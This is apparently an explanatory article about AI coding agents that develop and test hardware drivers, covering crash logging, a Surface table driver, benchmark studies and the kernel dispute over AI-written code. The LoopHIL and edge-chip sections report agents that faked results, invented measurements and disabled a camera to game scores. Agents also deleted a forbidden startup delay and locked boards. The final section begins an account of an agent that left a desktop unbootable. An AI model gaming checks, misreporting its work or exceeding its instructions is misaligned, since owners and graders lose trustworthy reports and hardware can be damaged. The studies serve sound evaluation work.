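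An engineer at Igalia had an ARM board whose serial console printed nothing after the bootloader's messages, so he could not tell whether the kernel had started. He inserted an instruction that reboots the board at the beginning of the kernel's code. The board rebooted repeatedly, which proved that the code was running. He then moved the instruction further along, checking each time whether the board still rebooted, and narrowed the hang down to a function that checks the description of the board's hardware. Each boot answers one yes-or-no question, so the method suits an agent that can control the board and repeat the test many times.

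If no second computer is recording the kernel's messages, the machine has to save them itself. Linux's pstore writes the last messages to storage that survives a restart, such as a reserved part of the RAM or the small memory where a PC's firmware keeps its settings. Iordache's *Ramoops oops/panic logger* describes the RAM version. After the restart, the messages appear as files that the agent can read. New records overwrite old ones, so the harness should copy the files to disk before it tries anything else.

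The main weakness of pstore is that the broken kernel has to write the log itself. Igalia adds that the firmware on many machines corrupts the RAM during startup, which makes the RAM version of pstore useless on those machines. The firmware's settings memory is more reliable, but it may be too small for even a short log.

Kdump can save everything in a crashed kernel's memory, not just the last lines of the log. At startup, the kernel sets aside some memory and loads a second kernel into it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for Kdump*. When the main kernel panics, the machine uses kexec to jump to the second one, which can copy the crashed kernel's memory to disk or to another computer. The agent can then inspect what each processor was doing when the crash occurred.

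According to Igalia, the reserved memory comes to roughly 150 to 250 MB on newer kernels, and the resulting file may be several gigabytes. As with any kexec jump, the disk controller may not work properly without a full restart, which would leave the second kernel with nowhere to save the file. An agent experimenting on that controller's driver is especially likely to run into this problem.

People often discover problems with crash dumps only after the crash they wanted to study. The FreeBSD developer found that the system could not write its dumps because the 2 GB set aside for them was too small. Linux lets root trigger a panic deliberately, so an agent can test crash dumps before relying on them. An idle machine is best for this test, because even a deliberate panic can damage data.

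### What a hard hang leaves behind

In a hang, the machine stops responding without reporting an error. Linux can detect some hangs itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Softlockup detector and hardlockup detector (aka nmi_watchdog)* defines a soft lockup as a bug that keeps the kernel looping for more than 20 seconds without letting other tasks run. The kernel then prints a trace of what it was doing, but by default it stays locked up. A setting makes the kernel panic when it detects a soft lockup, which gives pstore and kdump a chance to save the evidence.

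In a hard lockup, a processor is stuck for more than 10 seconds and doesn't respond even to ordinary interrupts, the signals devices send to interrupt its work. A special interrupt that the processor cannot block may still get through. If it does, and the owner has configured the detector that uses it, kdump starts.

In the worst case, no processor can execute another instruction, for example because one of them is waiting for a response from a device that is switched off. No detector runs, and neither pstore nor kdump saves anything. After someone cuts the power, only data already written to disk or sent over a cable remains. The agent's record of its last attempt may then be the only evidence, but it is quite good evidence. If the agent wrote "about to read this register" and the next boot found no crash log, the read probably caused the hang, though the agent would have to repeat it to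 check that this wasn't a coincidence.

Iordache describes a way to learn a little more from such a hang. Ramoops can record the kernel's function calls in the surviving part of the RAM while the machine is still working normally. If the firmware does not overwrite that RAM and the reset does not cut power to it, the last entries show roughly where the kernel stopped.

### The Surface table's driver

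The owner of the 2008 Surface table gave his agent almost everything this cycle requires. The table has five infrared cameras under its screen, and a PCI card in its computer processes their images. Microsoft released the card's drivers only for 32-bit Windows Vista and never published their source code. The owner, a security engineer who had never worked on the Windows kernel, wanted to run 64-bit Windows 11.

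*Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude* describes a setup in which Claude Code ran on an Ubuntu Linux computer that held the card and three virtual machines. The first virtual machine ran 32-bit Windows 7 with the original driver, as a reference. The second ran 64-bit Windows 11 and was the target for the new driver. The third also ran Windows 11 and had a kernel debugger, connected to the target by a virtual serial line. Claude could log in to each virtual machine by SSH, and a shared folder on the Ubuntu computer held the code and the compiled drivers.

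Only one virtual machine could use the card at a time. Claude moved the card between them by editing their configuration files, so it could run the same test on the original driver and then on its own driver. The owner also told Claude to write scripts for common jobs such as copying, building and starting the driver, which cut the time it wasted on mistakes in long commands.

Claude planned the driver in layers and ran the tests at each stage. It began with a driver that did nothing except load, then added the interface that programs use, still without touching the card. It then connected to the card, loaded the card's firmware, set up communication with it and fetched pictures. This order made the early crashes easy to interpret, because the hardware could not have caused them.

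The crash on the first load happened because Claude expected Windows to compare the contents of one of the structures that a driver supplies, but Windows identifies that structure by its address in memory. The 31 later crashes were spread over the rest of the implementation. Some of the tests the driver was passing by the end of the five-hour overnight run checked nothing.

This agent was tethered, so after each of the 32 crashes it only had to reset a virtual machine.

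An on-device agent would have lost its harness in each of the 32 crashes. With automatic restart and a good record of each attempt, it might have lost a few minutes each time, plus any unsaved work. Without them, the first attempt to load a driver would have ended the night's work unless someone stayed up to restart the machine. At one crash a night, 32 crashes would have taken more than a month, whereas the whole project took four weeknights.

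The on-device agent would also have had no easy way to compare its driver with the original. It would have had to restart the machine in an old 32-bit version of Windows, where its harness might not run.

The Surface setup still had one weak point. The card was in the same physical computer as the harness, so a fault that froze that computer would also have stopped the agent. Trifonov's graphics cards failed in roughly this way and could not be moved to another virtual machine until the whole server had rebooted. Nothing similar happened with the Surface card, though that may be due more to the card than to the setup.

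### What a hang costs

A simple formula shows why recovery matters so much:

expected cycle time = build time + test time + (chance of a hang × recovery time)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a build takes 6 minutes, a test takes 2 minutes including any normal reboot, and one attempt in five hangs the machine. If recovery takes 3 minutes, the expected cycle time is 6 + 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 minutes. If the hung machine waits 8 hours (480 minutes) for a person, the expected cycle time rises to 6 + 2 + 0.2 × 480 = 104 minutes.

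Three minutes is realistic for a machine that restarts by itself, since the FreeBSD developer's was back in two or three. Manual work can also be quick if the person is already there, and the 8 hours in the example are due to the person's absence. Altimit, writing software for Sony's PSP handheld console, spent 3 to 5 minutes on each manual test, mostly waiting. He replaced this with a second computer that installs the new version over Wi-Fi, reboots the console and reads the logs.

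Over an 8-hour night, the agent with quick recovery would get through about 55 attempts. The other agent would reach its first hang on the fifth attempt on average, after about 40 minutes, and then do nothing until morning.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. Cutting the build from 6 minutes to 3 reduces the shorter cycle from 8.6 minutes to 5.6, but the longer one only from 104 to 101. Even imperfect automatic recovery shortens the longer cycle far more. If nine hangs in ten clear in 3 minutes and the tenth still waits 8 hours for a person, the average recovery takes 50.7 minutes and the expected cycle falls to about 18 minutes. More than half of that time still comes from the hangs that need a person.

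## What measurements from the physical device add

An agent that recovers quickly from crashes can make dozens of attempts in a night, but it also has to find out how each one went. It needs a sensor or a person to learn how much current a chip draws, how hot it gets, exactly when a pin changes, what a radio transmits or what appears on a screen. It can't get this information from a compiler, which checks only that code follows the rules of the language, or from a log, which contains only what a programmer decided to record.

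The measurement often comes from a person. A reader commenting on a Tom's Hardware article had an agent install the driver for a small touch screen on a Raspberry Pi 5. The touch coordinates were flipped, and the agent corrected them after the reader pointed this out. The agent probably could not have found the fault alone, because nothing on the Pi recorded where the finger actually was.

Measurements can also contradict what seems obvious from the code. *Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues, 2026) measured a small chip that recognises objects in pictures and found that it used the least energy per picture at its highest clock speed. Lowering the clock speed seems like a good way to save energy because it reduces the current the chip draws, but the chip then takes so much longer on each picture that it uses more energy.

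The same team had a radio chip that returned the wrong version number. An oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed that the microcontroller was sending the right signals. The radio was returning a bad first byte after power-up, and discarding that byte fixed the problem. Without the oscilloscope, an agent might have kept rewriting code that was already correct.

Simulated hardware can catch some of these faults. *EmbedGym* (2026) describes an emulator that tests firmware against four increasingly strict requirements, which start with compiling and booting and include timing. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues ran all 420 trials in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (2026) in simulation, but they warn that simulation does not replace testing on a real device. Their simulator passed sensor readings to the firmware as serial messages,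 so a loose wire or a noisy sensor could not affect the result.

### LoopHIL's radio bench

The most detailed test of agents with measuring instruments is LoopHIL, which Shah and colleagues published in October 2026. Their bench has two software-defined radios, which can transmit or receive many kinds of signal under program control. One transmits, and the other serves as a receiver and as a spectrum analyzer, which shows signal strength at each frequency. A microcontroller board acts as a backscatter tag, which generates no radio wave of its own and sends data by switching its antenna to change how it reflects another transmitter's wave. The bench also has a commercial receiver, a logic analyzer that records when the tag's pin switches, and a meter that measures the tag's power.

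The four tasks get harder as they involve more devices:

1. Transmit a plain radio wave, called a carrier, at a set frequency and power.
2. Switch the carrier on and off to send packets, and decode 100 of them.
3. Send packets from the backscatter tag, and again decode 100.
4. Make the tag alternate between two frequencies so that the commercial receiver accepts 500 packets.

Six models attempted each task, three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5) and three from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna). Haiku and Luna are the small models.

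Shah and colleagues compared two conditions, and the agent had access to the hardware in both. In the baseline, the model ran in its vendor's own coding agent, with a shell and the bench attached. In the other, it could reach the bench only through LoopHIL, which supplied tested tools for building firmware and controlling the devices, notes by radio experts, limits on what the radios could transmit, and automatic checks. LoopHIL's instruments returned results such as the carrier frequency or the error rate, because models struggle with long lists of raw samples. The experiment therefore measures the effect of LoopHIL as a whole, not the effect of giving an agent access to hardware.

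### The verification ladder

The automatic checks form what Shah and colleagues call a verification ladder. Before testing starts, the agent writes a specification of the frequency, power, bit rate and packet format. The harness locks the specification, and each task has a minimum standard, so the agent cannot make its own test easier later.

The ladder then takes its own measurements and stops at the first failure, because the later checks would mean little. For example, it measures the tag's signals relative to the carrier's actual frequency, so that an error in the carrier does not look like a fault in the tag. The ratio between the measured and expected frequency offsets from the carrier gives the error in the tag's clock, which lets an agent discover a timer that is off by half a percent. The agent receives the name of the device that failed, the kind of fault, the measured value and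 a suggested fix.

Passing the ladder does not guarantee a working link, because the ladder decodes packets with a laboratory radio that tolerates more timing error than the commercial receiver does. Shah and colleagues therefore graded every run separately. They decoded the agent's recording with their own software, confirmed that the recording came from the radio, and on the fourth task compared the agent's log with the receiver's output.

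### How much LoopHIL helped

With LoopHIL, the models completed 19 of 24 runs (79 per cent), against 13 of 24 (54 per cent) in the baseline. On the hardest task they completed five of six runs instead of one, which the abstract reports as a rise from 17 to 83 per cent. When a model finished a task in both conditions, it typically took half the time and half the output tokens with LoopHIL.

Each model attempted each task only once in each condition, and Shah and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals. The outcome differed in six of the 24 pairs of runs, and in all six the model failed in the baseline and succeeded with LoopHIL. If LoopHIL made no difference and the pairs were independent, all six would favour it by chance about once in 64 experiments. For the hardest task alone, where four pairs differed, all four would favour it about once in 16. The same six models appear in every task,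 so the pairs are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than these odds suggest. It still favours LoopHIL, but the exact percentages could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

It is also unclear which part of LoopHIL helped. On the hardest task, Shah and colleagues credit the receiver tools, which saved the agent from configuring the commercial receiver from scratch. That benefit comes more from having ready-made software than from measuring the device.

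Adding the logic analyzer to the third task gives some evidence about the effect of instruments themselves. With the analyzer available, agents using LoopHIL completed five of six runs, up from four, while baseline agents completed two, down from three. Every agent using LoopHIL took readings with the analyzer, but only two baseline agents did. One of those two had evidence that the tag's processor was not running but blamed the wiring.

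Shah and colleagues repeated the hardest task with an energy meter and told the agents to reduce the tag's power once the link worked. With LoopHIL, completions fell from five of six to one. The extra work used up time, and each change to save power could shift the tag's timing enough for the receiver to reject its packets, even when the tag still passed the ladder. Baseline completions rose from one to two, which shows how much chance can affect single runs. Five of the six runs that measured power reduced it, by 19 to 96 per cent, and their tags still sent valid packets.

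### Claims without measurements

In seven baseline runs, all with the two small models, the agent reported success with results that the hardware did not support. It wrote the expected answer into the results file, reported values that no measurement could produce, or generated the "measurement" in software. A grader who trusted the files would have counted all seven runs as successes.

There were four such runs with LoopHIL, again all from the small models. Haiku and Luna completed only three of their eight LoopHIL runs between them, while the other four models completed all 16 of theirs. Shah and colleagues found that a small model often repeated the same failure after the ladder had identified the faulty layer. In three runs of the power test, the agent reported figures it had never measured, and in another it claimed a saving although power use had gone up.

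A laptop's owner has the same problem when an agent reports that the laptop is repaired. An instrument helps only if a person or a separate program checks that the reported reading came from it.

### Models on edge chips

Zhang and colleagues published a larger study in June 2026. Their agents had to make neural networks run on edge chips, the small, low-power processors in devices such as wildlife cameras and wearable sensors. In some tasks, the agent had to shrink a network until it fitted on the chip. In others, it edited the firmware to reduce the chip's peak current, energy use or temperature while the chip did the same work. The harness compiled each attempt, loaded it onto the board and measured it.

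Six models, all older than most of those in the LoopHIL study, worked with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent learned only its score and whether its attempt had worked. At the middle level, it also had datasheets and manuals. At the highest, it also received details such as memory use, the board's serial output and the measured current. The agent could make up to ten attempts per run.

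The share of attempts that produced a working result within the task's limits was:

| Task | Score only | With manuals | With full hardware feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, MAX78000 chip | 0% | 3.3% | 27.5% |
| Speech transcription, STM32N6 chip | 16.7% | 19.2% | 36.7% |
| Peak current of 32 mA or less, MAX78000 | 15.9% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Lower energy use, MAX78000 | 25.0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
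| At most 37 °C in a room at 25 °C, ESP32-S3 chip | 13.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| At most 51 °C on a warm surface, ESP32-S3 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Full feedback gave the highest average on every task, but Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes succeeded without it. With only the score, and at its lower reasoning setting, Opus produced a working speech program in 60 per cent of its attempts. On the peak-current task it did better with the manuals alone (90 per cent) than with full feedback (70 per cent). Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that leading models such as Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have a success rate of zero without hardware feedback. That is true of those two models on object detection but not across the study.

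Even in the setting labelled "without hardware feedback", the score came from the physical chip. As in the LoopHIL study, every agent had some contact with real hardware, and the comparison is about how much detail each received. Every model's individual rate is a multiple of ten per cent, which suggests one run of ten attempts per model and setting. The attempts within a run build on one another, so they are not independent trials.

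Full feedback mainly helped more models reach a working program, but it did not always produce the best one. An agent with only manuals achieved the lowest peak current, reducing it from 37.19 mA to 17.64 mA. In object detection, however, Gemini with full feedback scored 18.03 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 14.15 per cent for a human expert's network.

A common failure was firmware that compiled but then hung after a change of clock speed or never woke from sleep. The board's serial output showed how far the program had run. Agents trying to lower the temperature slowed the processor so much that it missed a 60-second deadline. Some of them treated this as a firmware fault and kept slowing the processor.

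An agent trying to improve a measured number may find ways to do so without doing the work. Agents turned off the camera, fed the network made-up pictures and printed the completion message without running the job. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to reject such attempts, and checked its decisions by hand.

To save power, agents also removed a protection. The original firmware waited two seconds at startup before entering deep sleep, so that the programming cable could still communicate with the board. The instructions explicitly forbade removing this delay, but agents deleted it, and the board locked until a person reset it by hand.

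### Notes from people who have used the hardware

An agent can also get hardware knowledge from notes written in advance. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* with a benchmark, IoT-SkillsBench. It covers the Arduino Mega, ESP32-S3 and nRF52840 boards. The last two use professional development systems, ESP-IDF and Zephyr, which have fewer public examples than Arduino's. The 42 tasks use 23 kinds of components and range from blinking a light to coordinating several sensors.

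The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote each program in one pass, without feedback from the board. It had either no notes, notes written by a newer Claude model, or notes written by embedded-systems experts. A person then spent about 100 hours checking every program's behaviour on the real board.

Adding up the first attempts on all three boards gives these results:

| Notes | Worked | Failed to compile or load | Loaded but behaved wrongly |
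|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 of 126 | 11 | 28 |
| Written by a model | 84 of 126 | 7 | 35 |
| Written by experts | 120 of 126 | 0 | 6 |

Without notes, most failures were in code that would have compiled. The model's notes reduced compile failures, but more code then behaved wrongly on the board. Li and colleagues think such notes can reinforce a model's mistaken assumptions about a platform. This seems likely, since the model wrote the notes from memory, without datasheets or error logs.

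The experts had much more to work from. For each task, they saw the code a model had written without notes, any compiler errors and what the board had done, so their notes could draw on earlier hardware tests. This gave them a large advantage on these tasks. The experiment does not show how well their notes would work on new tasks, or that a model with the same evidence would write bad notes. An agent that has just debugged a device would have that evidence, so that might be a good time for it to write notes.

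Even with the experts' notes, two tasks remained unsolved after five attempts. In one, a 5-volt clock module made a 3.3-volt board unstable, which no firmware change could fix. The other involved a rotary knob whose clockwise direction differs between manufacturers, so someone has to turn it and check the result.

### The MacBook and the mirror

Software can't easily check whether a screen is working, because a screenshot normally copies the picture from memory before the graphics hardware sends it to the panel. The screenshot can look perfect while the panel is dark or flickering. Pokhilko's laptop, whose panel never turned on, may well have been producing good screenshots. The chatbot Grok gave much the same explanation in a reply quoted in the blog post *MacBook looking at itself in a mirror to self-improve*.

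Justin Schroeder, a Linux developer, got round this cheaply with a mirror. On 9 September 2026 he posted a photograph of a MacBook on which an AI agent was using the webcam to view the screen's reflection. According to his post, the agent was improving support for AMD Radeon graphics chips in Omarchy, a version of Linux designed for use with agents. TechRadar's *AI on Intel MacBook laptop uses webcam and mirror* lists distorted images, flicker and wrong resolutions among the faults an agent could detect this way.

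The post consists of one sentence and the photograph. It does not name the agent, describe any fault the agent found, or give the number of attempts, successes or human interventions. Tom's Hardware only infers that the machine is an older Intel model. TechRadar's headline includes "without a programmer in the loop", but the article acknowledges that the setup does not show how reliable the method is or that an agent can produce a complete driver by itself.

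The method also has physical limits. A webcam adjusts its own brightness and colour balance, so it is unreliable for detecting small colour errors, and it can miss flicker that is faster than its frame rate. A black screen looks the same whatever caused it. If the new driver crashes the laptop, the camera stops too.

### From a test board to a laptop

All three studies used boards alongside another computer, and none tested an agent running on the device itself. The finding most likely to apply to such an agent is that code that compiles and loads often fails on the device, and there is no reason to expect a laptop's drivers to be different. The agent's claims should also still need independent checking, because their unreliability comes more from the model than from the board.

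The success rates probably do not apply to laptops. A microcontroller runs one program, which the harness can replace completely, and LoopHIL reset the bench before every run. A laptop runs many programs and keeps settings from one boot to the next, so the agent has more possible causes to consider when something fails. The tasks also had numerical targets set in advance, such as 500 packets or 32 mA, whereas an owner who wants a laptop to sleep properly usually has no such target.

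A full computer can usually report its own temperatures, fan speeds, battery drain and Wi-Fi signal strength, and it can use a microphone to check whether its speakers work. These measurements are often enough to compare two versions of a driver. Signals between chips are harder to measure because a laptop rarely has a convenient place to attach a logic analyzer. A Wi-Fi card also cannot confirm by itself that it is transmitting at the right power.

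Measuring a machine with software that runs on it can also change the result. Intel processors have counters that estimate the energy used by the processor and memory, and software reads them through the kernel. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (Diamond and Stoico, 2026) tested five tools that use these counters. At a thousand readings a second, the tools slowed the measured programs by 0.25 to 46.75 per cent, depending on the tool. Most of them were not designed for that rate, and one reading a second normally adds very little overhead. An agent comparing two drivers should at least use the same tool and rate for both, and do as little else as possible on the machine during the test.

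The counters also do not cover the screen or the Wi-Fi card, which greatly affect a laptop's battery life. A power meter at the wall socket includes them, but it cannot separate one component from another, and the battery must not be charging during the test. The meter, or a phone pointed at the screen, also keeps working when the laptop crashes, and the owner can read it without relying on the agent.

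## Why passing tests do not show that a driver works

Even when its readings come from the real device, a test checks only what somebody wrote it to check. For example, Claude wrote a specification of the original Windows camera driver for the 2008 Surface table, turned it into tests and then wrote a new driver to pass them. After a night of crashes and resets, the new driver passed the whole suite. That result was real, unlike the readings some models invented on LoopHIL's bench, but *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude* lists what went wrong anyway.

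### What the Surface tests missed

Of the suite's 227 tests, 34 would effectively always have passed, because they sent requests to the driver and logged the replies without comparing them with anything. Sub-agents, which are extra sessions that the main agent starts for side tasks, found these tests by checking the code against the suite.

When Claude first ran the tests on the original driver, 95 per cent passed immediately. This was good evidence that the specification was mostly accurate, but it could not reveal empty tests, because a test that accepts anything also accepts the original driver. A better way to find empty tests is to run the suite on a driver that should fail. Claude had one, an early version that accepted requests without touching the card. Any test of camera data that passed on that version needed checking.

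If the driver and its tests are written from the same specification, a mistake in the specification can also enter both and never cause a test to fail. An early draft of the specification confused the number of bytes in each row of a picture (640) with the number of rows (480). Claude found the mistake after the owner cleared its context and told it to criticise the specification. Running the tests on the original driver gave further protection, because that driver did not depend on the specification.

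The specification correctly gave the layout of the pictures as rows of 640 bytes. Claude spent hours on a conversion based on a routine in the original driver that rearranges pictures from tiles. The routine made it seem likely that the pictures Claude was fetching needed converting, until a raw dump showed that a simple copy was enough. Reading more of the original driver might not have helped, since finding a routine in a program does not prove that it runs on the data in question.

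After every test had passed, the owner looked at some captured pictures and found them garbled. The driver was using the wrong stride, which is the number of bytes from the start of one row to the start of the next. If rows are 640 bytes long and a program reads them as 650, the starting point drifts ten bytes further with each row, and the picture slants. After Claude fixed the stride, the owner compared the pictures with the original driver's and found that they were flipped.

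A flipped picture has the same size and average brightness as a correct one, so both pass simple checks. Claude could have looked at the pictures, since it accepts images as input, but it overlooked this option. Four of the five cameras also have a checkerboard pattern around the edges of their view that shows which way up the picture should be. A test could have checked for that pattern, but Claude did not have this information.

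The last fault came to light when the owner noticed that the new driver took much longer than the original to start streaming, because Claude had made it fetch four frames as a warm-up. Once Claude removed the warm-up, some pictures contained torn data. The driver used double buffering, in which the card fills one area of memory while the driver reads another. Claude had implemented this incorrectly, so the driver was reading the wrong area, and the warm-up had hidden the symptoms. An agent without the original driver for comparison might well have put the warm-up back, since the pictures had looked fine with it.

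Public test suites have similar limits. IlSoftware.it's *Linux su Apple M4 accelera* describes Ho and Sheth's graphics driver as conformant with the OpenGL ES 3.0 standard, but Ho still thinks it needs serious testing.

### Faults that come and go

The flipped pictures were easy to recognise once somebody looked. A fault that appears in one start out of twenty is much harder to find, and an agent can easily believe it has fixed the fault when it just didn't appear in that run.

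The Surface suite gave some warning of this. Tests in which several programs used the cameras at once passed on some runs and failed on others. The original driver processed frames continually in the background, while Claude's did so only when a program made a request. An agent that reran such a test until it passed would have discarded evidence of this difference.

Timing is a common cause of intermittent faults. A driver for Apple's video decoder that did not wait for the hardware to catch up might work on easy videos and fail on demanding ones. Debugging messages slow a driver down, so a timing fault can disappear when the agent adds messages to look for it and return when the agent removes them.

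Heat can change the timing too, because a hot processor lowers its clock speed. Heat also makes some electrical faults more likely. An agent that restarts a laptop and runs a one-minute test may never test it while it is hot. The server graphics cards that Trifonov described usually failed only after a few days of use.

Putting a computer to sleep and waking it tests a different part of the driver, which restores the settings the device lost. Pokhilko's first patch passed the obvious test, because the screen worked, but it stopped the laptop from sleeping and waking. Sleep can also depend on a driver that seems unrelated. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the project could enable sleep on M3 Macs only after enabling the driver for their display controller.

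The same report describes how Apple resets its Thunderbolt controllers, which handle fast external connections. The driver has to change a few bits in the middle of the power manager's registers, and the developers took some time to realise that these writes served a purpose. An agent that shortens a recording by removing whatever seems unnecessary could easily drop such a write. If the controller was already running during the test, the driver would still pass, and it might fail only after the computer next sleeps.

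Two laptops sold under one name may also contain screens or Wi-Fi cards from different suppliers, and even parts of the same model vary a little. The only real remedy is to test more machines. Asahi Linux first required users to choose an "expert" option in its installer to get M3 support. Early adopters reported almost no problems, so the project removed that requirement. Their reports are encouraging, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many machines were used and roughly how many people had problems they did not report.

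### How many clean starts are enough

Suppose a driver fails in a fraction *p* of starts and each start is independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean starts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

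| Clean starts in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A driver that fails almost one time in ten can still start cleanly thirty times in a row. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 clean starts, or about ten hours at two minutes each. If the plan allows for one failure, it takes 473 starts.

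Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how many people use the driver. A laptop that starts once a day would fail three or four times a year, which its owner may accept. If 10,000 people install the same driver, about 100 of their laptops would fail every day. Torvalds makes a related point in Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel*, where he says "'low chance' is still not 'zero chance'" about trivial fixes that arrive late in a release cycle.

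A count of starts does not help with a fault like Trifonov's, which depended on how long the cards had been running. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, *T* days without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*T* failures per day, so it would take about 90 such days to show that a machine fails less than once a month.

The formula also holds only if the agent chose the version before the trials began. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a driver, each of which fails one start in ten, and keeps the first that survives 30 starts. Each version has a 4 per cent chance of surviving, but there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will. The agent should run a new set of trials on the version it chose, without counting the earlier starts. It should also start again after any change to the driver, because the earlier trials tested different code.

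Trials are not independent if they share a condition that affects the result. Three hundred restarts on one cool afternoon show very little about how the driver behaves on a hot laptop, and they don't test a cold start if the device stays powered during each restart. They also all use the same machine. If one laptop in ten has a part that the driver can't handle, a developer with a single laptop has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the fault, however many times the laptop is restarted. Showing that the fault affects fewer than 1 per cent of laptops would take 299 laptops, chosen at random.

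An agent can vary the conditions by mixing cold and warm starts, mains and battery power, and short and long sleeps. The bound then applies to the mixture as a whole. If 300 trials cover ten conditions equally, each condition gets only 30, and the driver could still fail almost 10 per cent of the time in any one of them.

### The dispute over agent-written kernel code

Maintainers often do not own the device that a submitted driver is for, so they have to judge the driver by its code, its test results and the sender's reputation. Asahi Linux and the main kernel project disagree about whether it matters that a model wrote the code.

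Asahi Linux bans code, documentation and engineering decisions largely created by a model. Contributors who break the rule get one warning and are then permanently excluded. The board objects on copyright grounds because a model may reproduce its training data, possibly including leaked Apple documents, and the project could not afford a lawsuit in the United States. It also objects to the energy, water and hardware that models consume. On engineering grounds, the board argues that a model cannot judge whether its output is true or indicate when it lacks an answer. In the board's view, only an expert could use such a tool safely, and an expert would have little need for it.

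In November 2026 the project also moved all its code to the GNU General Public License, under which anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its source code on the same terms. According to It's FOSS's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL*, people had taken unfinished code from developers' personal copies and published it without credit, or had used AI to rewrite it and hide its origin. Asahi did not name these people, and It's FOSS does not count Gravity Linux among them.

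The main kernel project instead requires a human to sign off any generated code and take responsibility for its quality and any legal problems, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). Contributors also had to declare AI help with a tag, but most apparently did not. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes prepared for Linux 7.3 carried the tag, while the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90 per cent of contributors used models. Senior maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the tag. The removal was still a proposal when Linuxiac covered it in *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

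Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wanted to replace the tag with some form of required disclosure. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. Torvalds replied that by the same logic contributors should give up compilers and text editors. His own standard was "I expect people to understand what they are doing."

Torvalds had also said in July, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects". PC Gamer's *It's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either* shows that he was responding to a discussion of Sashiko, an AI system that reviews patches, not AI-written drivers. In October he wanted maintainers to give low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools.

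### Neither rule replaces testing

The Surface project partly supports Asahi's engineering argument. Claude spent hours on a false theory and did not look at its own pictures, but its sub-agents found the 34 empty tests. The board's argument also leaves out people like the table's owner, who had no experience with the Windows kernel but could see that a picture was upside down or that a driver was slow to start. The owner could catch these faults because the original driver was there for comparison, so the board's argument is stronger for hardware with no working driver.

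A ban does not remove faults from code that people write, either. Linux Stans describes a kernel bug report that Torvalds found too obscure to follow. He used a model to make sense of it, and a test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating back to 2013. Asahi's legal objection is separate, because a driver could pass every test and still contain copied code.

Torvalds's standard would have exposed some of the Surface faults. Anyone who read the 34 tests carefully would have seen that they compared nothing, and a reader who understood double buffering might have noticed the wrong buffer. But the theory about tiles came from reading code, and only the raw data disproved it. Reading the code also could not have shown which way up each camera sits in the table.

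Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, but his own work that month still needed other people to check it. Under his direction, Claude Code wrote ten patches, together with their tests, to speed up reads of one file by many processors at once. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports a 23-fold gain in a synthetic benchmark, although Torvalds expected far less in real use. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations happens first.

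It is also harder to require people to understand the driver code they submit when the hardware is undocumented. Nobody learned why the first compute code in Ho's M4 driver had failed. A person submitting the working version could explain what it does, but perhaps not why the hardware needs it.

Pinchart's case for disclosure is stronger for drivers than Torvalds allowed, although a tag that only marks AI use would not help much. Someone on the kernel mailing list asked how much help the tag was meant to cover, with examples ranging from a patch generated in one go to a fix that a person wrote by hand after debugging with a model. A driver's reviewer would learn more from knowing whether one model wrote both the code and the tests, and how many machines the contributor tried. The maintainers suggested describing AI use in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The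 contributor could also include a line there such as "30 clean starts on one laptop, sleep not tested".

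## Unbootable machines and lost data, and how they are recovered

Coding agents have left some machines unable to start and have erased files that the owners could not get back. These failures need different remedies, because a spare kernel can start a machine whose new kernel is broken but cannot restore deleted files, and a backup of those files does not repair the bootloader.

### Shlegeris's desktop

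The best-known unbootable machine belonged to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. In 2024 he was using an agent he had written, a few hundred lines of Python that let Claude run commands on his laptop. He wanted to log in to his desktop computer, which ran Ubuntu Linux, but did not know its address. According to his post, reproduced in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he asked the agent whether it could connect to the desktop by SSH under the username buck, then walked away and forgot about it.

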